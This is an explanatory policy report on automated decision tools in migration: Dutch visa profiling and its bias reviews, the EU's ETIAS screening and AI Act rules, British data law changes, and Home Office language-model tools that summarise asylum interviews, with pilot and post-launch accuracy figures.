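The Dutch foreign ministry uses a system called Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (information-supported decision-making) to grade applications for short visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. The ministry has used it since 2015, according to *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the newspaper NRC, though the government's public register gives the start date as 2017.

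The Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision* describes software that first checks whether the ministry or other migration agencies hold information about the applicant, sponsor or employer. It then compares the application with profiles built from earlier applications. Simple if-then rules turn the results into advice to handle the application on a fast, regular or intensive track.

The profiles use nationality, gender and age along with details such as the purpose of the trip and the place of application. One covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo. Another covered unmarried Nepalese men aged about 35 to 40 who wanted to visit as tourists. In March 2023 the ministry refused 33% of applications on the intensive track and 3.5% of those on the normal track.

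The ministry's own data protection officer, who checks its compliance with the GDPR, had warned about the system since at least 2021. From the middle of 2022, according to Lighthouse Reports, the officer pressed the ministry to stop the profiling immediately. The officer objected that the ministry was treating people unequally partly because of their nationality. According to the Landsadvocaat's *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP* (2023), a note from the state's lawyers, the officer also regarded nationality as indirectly sensitive data. The GDPR mostly forbids using data that reveals ethnic origin, so this argument could have ended the profiling.

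The Dutch foreign ministry kept using its visa profiling system. Lighthouse and NRC published leaked documents about the dispute in 2023, and the data protection authority summoned the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain the system in person, according to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023).

The ministry had some legal support from an appeal court in The Hague, which held in February 2023 that distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if nationality is relevant to deciding the application correctly. The ministry cited this ruling in a later Tweede Kamer (lower house of parliament) document. In *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen*, two outside consultants, Terstegge and Hutter (2022), also found the process acceptable, but only if the algorithm contained no bias, which they could not determine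 without a statistical study.

### What the Dutch reviews tested

The ministry then commissioned two statistical studies, each covering nearly 2.5 million applications. It rejected the first, by the government technology team Rijks ICT Gilde. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024), Hoekstra's successor, Hanke Bruins Slot, said the team had studied the link between the track and the official's decision instead of studying the algorithm. She also said the team had wrongly treated the intensive track as a prediction that the applicant was dishonest.

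SigmaRed Technologies, a Canadian company, carried out the second study and found no disproportionate discrimination by age, marital status, gender or nationality, with one exception. Yemenis scored 0.52 on a measure where 0.8 to 1.2 was acceptable. The ministry attributed this to their asylum claims. About 2% of Yemenis who received a visa later applied for asylum, compared with 0.17% of visa recipients of other nationalities. The difference is large, but about 98% of the Yemenis did not apply, and those who did were exercising a legal right.

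SigmaRed's result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company compared the software's advice with the historical data behind it. If officials had once refused Moroccans too readily, software that gave Moroccans similarly severe advice could pass the test. SigmaRed Technologies' *Technical Bias Assessment Report* also treats traditional measures as inapplicable, on the grounds that the software sorts applications and makes no prediction that could be wrong. That rules out the false positive rate, although it would be useful to know how many people on the intensive track would have complied with their visas.

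Bruins Slot also pointed out that the refusal rate on the intensive track had fallen from almost 56% in 2017 to about 33%. This is reasonable evidence against a loop in which refusals keep pushing the rate up. But the rate would also fall if the software sent more low-risk people to the intensive track.

The ministry tested whether the labels influenced its staff, which few immigration agencies have done. In the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Bias experiment* (2024), 42 visa officials decided six fictitious applications, and the label on each application varied between officials. The analysis excluded one application because every official approved it.

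| Label | Decisions | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70 | 60% |
| Regular | 69 | 68% |
| Intensive | 67 | 61% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and the ministry concluded that the labels do not influence decisions. The results make a very large effect unlikely. But with about 70 decisions per label, the margin of error on the gap between the fast and intensive labels is about plus or minus 16 percentage points, so an effect that caused one extra refusal for every ten applicants could easily have gone undetected.

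Officials in the experiment read a short paper file and could go with their first instinct. The experiment therefore tested whether the word "intensive" prejudices an official, but not whether the extra scrutiny of a real file on the intensive track leads to more refusals of eligible people.

The register still listed the system as in use in March 2025. According to the register, the human intervention is meaningful, and the ministry compares decisions with the software's advice to check whether staff follow it blindly. The full data protection assessment is not public. Also in March 2025, *Motie van het lid Ceder c.s* (Ceder, 2025), a parliamentary motion, called for a new investigation using a stricter framework from the Dutch human rights institute, after Amnesty International had called the profiling discriminatory. The government has since accepted that researchers need to examine more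 closely how automated selection affects the staff who handle the files.

### The EU travel authorisation system

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply similar profiling to people who do not need a visa, such as Americans and Britons. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, travellers fill in an online form before their trip. Software compares the answers with European and international police and migration databases, a special watch list and screening rules.

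The regulation describes the screening rules as an algorithm for profiling. They compare each applicant with risk indicators that combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, sets the indicators after consulting a board of national officials and Europol, the EU police agency. An indicator may not be based only on age or sex, and it may not use characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation at all. A combination of nationality, city and education could still single out an ethnic group.

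The unit can base an indicator on a high rate of overstaying or of ETIAS refusals among a group of travellers. The British streaming tool also counted past refusals, so ETIAS could develop the same feedback loop.

If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation without human involvement. If it finds one, the Frontex unit checks within 12 hours whether the match concerns the applicant. A genuine or doubtful match goes to officials in one member state, who can ask for documents or, exceptionally, an interview. They may never refuse someone automatically because of a risk indicator and must assess each person's risk individually. Anyone they refuse can appeal in that country.

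This matches much of what the CJEU later required for air passengers. But an official can verify a name on a watch list far more easily than a claim that people of a certain age, occupation and city tend to overstay. The regulation requires officials to assess that claim individually but does not ensure that they have any individual evidence about it.

A Fundamental Rights Guidance Board regularly appraises how the screening rules affect people's rights and publishes an annual report. Its five members come from Frontex's fundamental rights office and consultative forum, the EU's fundamental rights agency and two data protection bodies. The board can only advise, so it cannot stop Frontex from using an indicator that the board considers discriminatory.

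The EU has postponed ETIAS several times. The timetable it announced in 2025 set the start for the last quarter of 2026, followed by at least six months in which travellers who have not applied can still enter if they meet the other conditions. Even if ETIAS starts on time, travellers will not strictly need an authorisation before spring 2027. There is no record yet of how often the screening rules flag people wrongly or how often officials clear them.

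### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. It classes four kinds of migration tool as high-risk:

- Lie detectors and similar tools.
- Systems that assess the security, health or irregular migration risk a person poses.
- Systems that help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including the reliability of evidence.
- Systems that detect or identify people, apart from those that only verify travel documents.

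Software that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the outcome. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. An agency could therefore claim the exemption for a program that files documents, but not for one that gives people risk scores.

Many older tools also fall outside the Act because it covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2025) reported that an inventory of its systems had found no high-risk AI and one "impactful" algorithm, which its visa department had already published in 2023. The Act's safeguards may depend on whether a model or an analyst chose the age range in a profile, even though the profile can affect a Surinamese applicant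 in the same way in either case.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

These duties cover the conditions for good review better than Article 22 does. But they do not require an agency to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Experiments suggest that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

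Outsiders will also find it hard to check compliance. Developers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The public can already learn more from the Dutch register about a tool that the Act probably does not cover. A person affected by a high-risk system has a right to an explanation of its role in the decision, subject to exceptions in other laws. But to use that right, they need to know or suspect that the authority used such a system.

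The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to migration tools. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and the EU amended the Act in 2026.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New migration tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Tools that public authorities are already using by then | 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant redesign |
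| Large EU databases in use before August 2027, including ETIAS | End of 2030 |

The later dates give agencies a reason to introduce a tool before December 2027 and then avoid major changes to it. If such a tool affects an asylum seeker's case in 2028, the Act may offer them little protection beyond its general bans, and they will have to rely on Article 22.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Software may now make significant decisions alone in most cases, provided that the organisation has a lawful basis for using the data. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

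The tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or ethnic origin. Most asylum claims contain sensitive data, so the change matters less for them. An ordinary visitor visa application may contain none, since nationality does not count as sensitive. Data protection law would then no longer prevent the Home Office from letting software refuse the application, although immigration law might. The department's IPIC tool, which recommends people for enforcement action, uses health records, so the tighter limits could still apply to its recommendations if they count as significant decisions and caseworkers approve them without real thought.

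The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, so applicants could make an argument like OQ's. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to require officials to read the underlying file, or to declare that a quick approval is enough.

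EU and British law now differ most for people who never complain. The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. In Britain, a visitor refused by software would usually have to request human review, and by then may have missed the wedding or funeral they hoped to attend.

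## Language-model summaries in British asylum decisions, 2024 to 2026

The Home Office gives asylum caseworkers two tools that use a language model to write text. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Neither tool scores applicants or recommends a decision, so nobody can detect over-reliance on them by comparing a recommendation with the caseworker's decision.

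### What the tools write

An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the summary tool turns it into a short document for the official deciding the claim. The version the Home Office tested in 2024 did not show where in the transcript each summary statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the tool simple.

The search tool works like a chatbot. An official might ask whether the police in a certain country protect gay men, and the tool writes an answer from the Home Office's country policy notes, which are themselves the department's summaries of other sources. Officials still have to open the full note.

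Both tools run on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation that the Open Rights Group published in October 2026. The group campaigns for digital rights and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

### How a summary can change a credibility finding

An applicant might say in her interview that the police arrested her "around March, I think, before the rains", while a letter from her lawyer in her home country dates the arrest to 9 February. If the summary gives the date as March, an official who compares it with the letter will see a contradiction. An official who read the transcript would see that her memory was uncertain, which UNHCR says should not decide a case.

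An omission can do as much harm. Suppose the same woman mentions a rape only late in the interview, and explains that she kept silent earlier because the first interpreter came from her home town. If the summary includes the rape but leaves out the explanation, she appears to have added to her story. The official may then disbelieve her and refuse the claim, although the software did not recommend refusal. In the refusal letter, the official would cite the late disclosure and need not mention the summary.

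A missing explanation can be harder to notice in a summary than a wrong date, which may clash with another document in the file. The summary still makes sense without the explanation, so an official can find the gap only by reading the transcript or remembering the interview. In a survey for *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), 73% of caseworkers said that they always or often decided claims under a model in which the interviewer also makes the decision. Many officials therefore have some memory of the interview, but one who needs a summary as a reminder has probably forgotten some of the details.

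*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, commissioned by the Open Rights Group, gives reasons to expect such errors. It cites research finding that language models give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and struggle with ambiguity and implied meaning. Asylum interviews are long, often go through an interpreter and may concern events that the applicant finds hard to describe directly. At least one of the studies tested summaries of short stories, so the research identifies risks but does not show how common such errors are in asylum cases.

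### What the 2024 pilots measured

The main evidence on both tools comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which compared caseworkers who had a tool with others who did not.

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
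| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Users of the summary tool saved 23 minutes, or 32%, when reviewing transcripts. Users of the search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers recorded the times themselves, and the Home Office chose offices that were available, so the savings may not be typical. The evaluation does not describe any random assignment of staff or cases.

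Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The caseworkers' comments about the tool therefore covered only the remaining 91%.

Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey. About 20 of them said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information. Campaigners often quote the finding that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries, which is about six people. Of the 39 people who answered the survey on the search tool, 79% were confident that the tool's answers matched the country notes and 5% were not.

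To test the quality of decisions, reviewers checked a sample from each group in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion in both. The Home Office concluded that the tools did not affect quality, but it does not give the sample sizes. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot, and about half the decisions had been satisfactory, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points. The result makes a large decline in quality unlikely, but the check could have missed a smaller one.

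The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, including 11 in the summary pilot. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because an official who has not noticed an omission cannot report that it influenced them. The evaluation did not test whether officials read the whole transcript or whether they would have decided any claim differently without the summary.

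The evaluation, published in April 2025, also did not follow the cases to appeal. Appeals were then taking nearly 50 weeks on average, so few refusals from late 2024 would have reached a judge. Most of those appeals should have finished by now. The Home Office could look up the results for both groups by hand, since there are only a few hundred cases.

The summary tool's saving of 23 minutes per case comes to about 383 hours over 1,000 cases. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, this is worth roughly £11,500. The barristers cite a report in *The Times* that an appeal costs about £4,000, so three extra appeals per 1,000 cases would cancel the saving. The evaluation could not determine whether either tool was good value.

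### What rereading does to the time saved

The summary tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, so reviewing each one took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. If a full reading takes 72 minutes and reading the summary takes 5, caseworkers with the tool had about 44 minutes left for the transcript itself.

| What the official reads | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
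| The summary only | 5 minutes | 67 minutes |
| The summary and 61% of the transcript | 49 minutes | 23 minutes |
| The summary and the whole transcript | 77 minutes | None (5 minutes lost) |

On these assumptions, officials in the pilot skipped about two-fifths of the transcript. The barristers suspect something similar, because they doubt the summaries would save any time if officials checked each one against the full record.

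A more favourable explanation is that the 72 minutes include several visits to the same transcript. If one full reading takes 45 minutes and finding passages again takes 27, a summary could cut the second figure to 4 even if officials still read every page. Some users described the summary as a refresher, but others said it saved them little time because it lacked references to the transcript. The pilot data cannot show which explanation is right, but records of which pages officials opened could.

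The Home Office could also require officials to reread the full transcript only before a refusal, when a missing fact is most likely to harm the applicant. Based on the figures in the table, officials would save 23 minutes on each grant and lose 5 on each refusal. If they refused half of all claims, the average saving would fall to 9 minutes. However, an official who had already decided to refuse might read the transcript mainly to confirm that decision.

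### The government's case

Ministers present the tools as helping applicants as well as taxpayers. In a press release quoted in EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, the Home Office said that faster decisions would prevent people from being "stuck in limbo". At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision, but the number of waiting cases had already fallen by 36% in a year, before all caseworkers had the summary tool.

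The department's main safeguard is that an official decides every claim. Alex Norris, then the asylum minister, told Parliament in a written answer that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, said that all caseworkers had "comprehensive training" on the search tool before its launch and that the department logs every question they ask the tool for auditing.

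That answer concerned training on the search tool, before the summary tool was fully in use. In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that the minister cited a general course called "AI for all" without describing its content or length. The Open Rights Group says that ministers and officials have given conflicting accounts of the training.

A better argument for the government would be that human readers also miss things. An official who is tired after 50 pages may overlook the applicant's explanation, and the barristers accept that reducing this mental effort could improve decisions. A fair test would therefore compare what officials overlook with and without the summary, using transcripts in which experts had already marked the important facts.

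### The legal opinion of 2026

The barristers dated their opinion 22 February 2026, and the Open Rights Group announced it in March in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, so it does not bind the Home Office or any court. The barristers relied on public information and did not see how caseworkers used the tools. They mistrusted the search tool partly because they assumed it gave no references, although pilot users said it provided sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries.

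An official must take every relevant fact into account. The barristers see no problem if the official reads all the source material, but they say a decision may be unlawful if the official relied on a summary that left out something important. They also argue that the Home Office had to investigate the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions before adopting them.

The department can answer the first point by citing its rule that officials must read everything. An applicant would then have to show that an official had broken the rule, probably by finding a fact in the transcript that the official ignored in the refusal. The argument about the duty to investigate does not depend on one official's conduct, so it is better suited to a judicial review of the whole system.

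The barristers make a related argument under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment and requires a rigorous assessment before a state removes someone who may face either. The opinion accepts that officials can use AI in this assessment with adequate safeguards, including a robust appeal, so the bill to replace the current route of appeal could affect the strength of the argument.

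The barristers believe that applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their claim, and to see the summary so that they can correct any errors before the decision. This argument does not require proof that the official skipped the transcript. The Home Office admits that it does not tell applicants about its use of AI. It says that it does not give them details of its processes or tools, and that AI has not changed this.

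A court might compare the summary to an official's private notes, as a Canadian judge did with the working notes in Chinook. Applicants can also obtain the transcript and the recording. But these do not show which statements the summary changed, and applicants may see the result only in a refusal letter.

**Data protection.** Summaries contain personal data, often about health, religion or sexuality. People have a legal right to see this data and have mistakes corrected, though the Home Office can refuse where complying would harm immigration control. The barristers cannot see how that exception would apply. They go too far in saying that any inaccurate summary will breach the law, because the accuracy rule requires only reasonable steps to correct errors. The complaint about access is more convincing, since applicants are unlikely to ask for a document they have never heard of. The 2025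 Act's safeguards for solely automated decisions would apply only if no official was meaningfully involved in the case.

Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and religions, among other groups. The barristers could not confirm that the Home Office had done this because it had not published its equality assessments, though the lack of publication does not establish a breach. The department says it carried out full assessments before the pilots, but these could not have included results from live use. According to its own evaluation, the summary pilot was also too small to test for differences between all groups.

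### From the pilots to full use

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers by July 2025. In November 2025, Norris said the summary tool would follow in the new year, and it came into use on 27 April 2026. The evaluation had recommended fixing known limitations before rollout, monitoring the tools closely at the start and evaluating them fully afterwards.

When an MP asked about monitoring, Norris said that specialists were testing the search tool and that caseworkers could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The same approach was still "being set out" for the summary tool. The Home Office had therefore started using the summary tool before it finished arranging how to monitor it. In August, the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that testing of the search tool had stopped, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

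Ministers also faced questions about the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, February 2025 guidance that tells departments to test AI tools, keep meaningful human control and be open with the public. Norris replied that the Home Office follows government guidance but had developed the pilots before the Playbook appeared. Alsherif and Deen describe this as confirmation that the department did not follow the Playbook, which is more than he said. His point about timing does not apply to the full launches, which came five and fourteen months after the guidance.

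The Playbook requires departments to list such tools on a public register. Neither tool was listed in October 2026. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that, according to the department, development began before registration became compulsory and the records are being completed retrospectively. In April, Tapp (2026) said in another ministerial answer, *Asylum*, that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments. The Open Rights Group has since seen only redacted versions.

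### What checks after the launch found

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. They failed 45, or 22%, and passed 139. The published figures do not explain the other 19. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them, or 15% of the original 203, failed again.

These rates may not measure the same thing as the 9% in the pilot, with which the Open Rights Group contrasts them. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. After the launch, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting to know the case or if it scored 2 or below for consistency. Illingworth found that the specialists also scored whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score for this could not make it fail. The failure rate may therefore miss the omissions that matter most to a credibility finding.

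The group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. This figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. Errors can be measured from a small share of summaries. If the 203 checked were a random sample, the estimated first-stage failure rate is between about 16% and 28%.

However, like the Home Office's samples of enforcement cases, the checks protect few individuals. At a failure rate of 15% to 22%, 150 to 220 of every 1,000 summaries would be bad, but specialists would check only three of the 1,000. In the pilot they had checked every summary, so full use removed the safeguard that had kept the worst ones from caseworkers.

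The inbox received seven error reports in four months. Officials may have noticed other mistakes and not reported them, but they are unlikely to have noticed many omissions without rereading the transcript. In its routine quality checks, the department assesses whether officials considered all the documents, but not whether the summary was accurate.

The Open Rights Group also found that monthly decisions after April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. This casts doubt on any claim that the tools have sped up the system, but does not show that they slowed it down, because staffing, the backlog and ministers' priorities also affect both figures.

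### The chief inspector's findings on asylum decisions

John Tuckett, the chief inspector, published the ICIBI report in June 2026. His inspectors collected their evidence between June and December 2025, before the summary tool launched, so their findings cannot show its effect. They do describe the officials who now have to review its output.

The Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to reach one of its top two quality grades. Inspectors calculated that in the year to October 2025, 54% did so, 40% were unsatisfactory although the outcome was probably right, and 6% were probably wrong or had failed on a matter such as safeguarding. The department's own figure for the top two grades was 62%. In the files, inspectors found that officials had not explored important facts properly or had recorded and assessed them poorly, and even an accurate summary cannot supply a fact that the interviewer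 never asked about.

The department planned to describe many unsatisfactory decisions as "correct decisions with errors". If it does, a decision that overlooked an important part of the transcript could count as correct in the published figures, which would make any harm from the summaries harder to detect.

Caseworkers also lacked the time and feedback they needed to review summaries well. In the inspectors' survey, 84% said senior managers cared more about the quantity of their work than its quality, and 2% said the reverse. Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months. After the Home Office changed its casework system, it could not give caseworkers' offices data on appeal outcomes, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Officials with little experience and a target to meet have good reason to rely on a summary, and few would have learned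 from an appeal that they had missed something.

The inspectors found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". In the summer of 2025, 52% of caseworkers who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used said the tools were accurate and relevant, and 40% said they improved productivity. These answers also cover other AI tools. Inspectors found that some officials had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the department did not permit Copilot for that work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

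Tuckett's office may examine the tools more closely. It asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspection topics for the following year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations. An inspector could compare a sample of refusals with both the summaries and the full transcripts to see whether facts missing from a summary were also missing from the decision.
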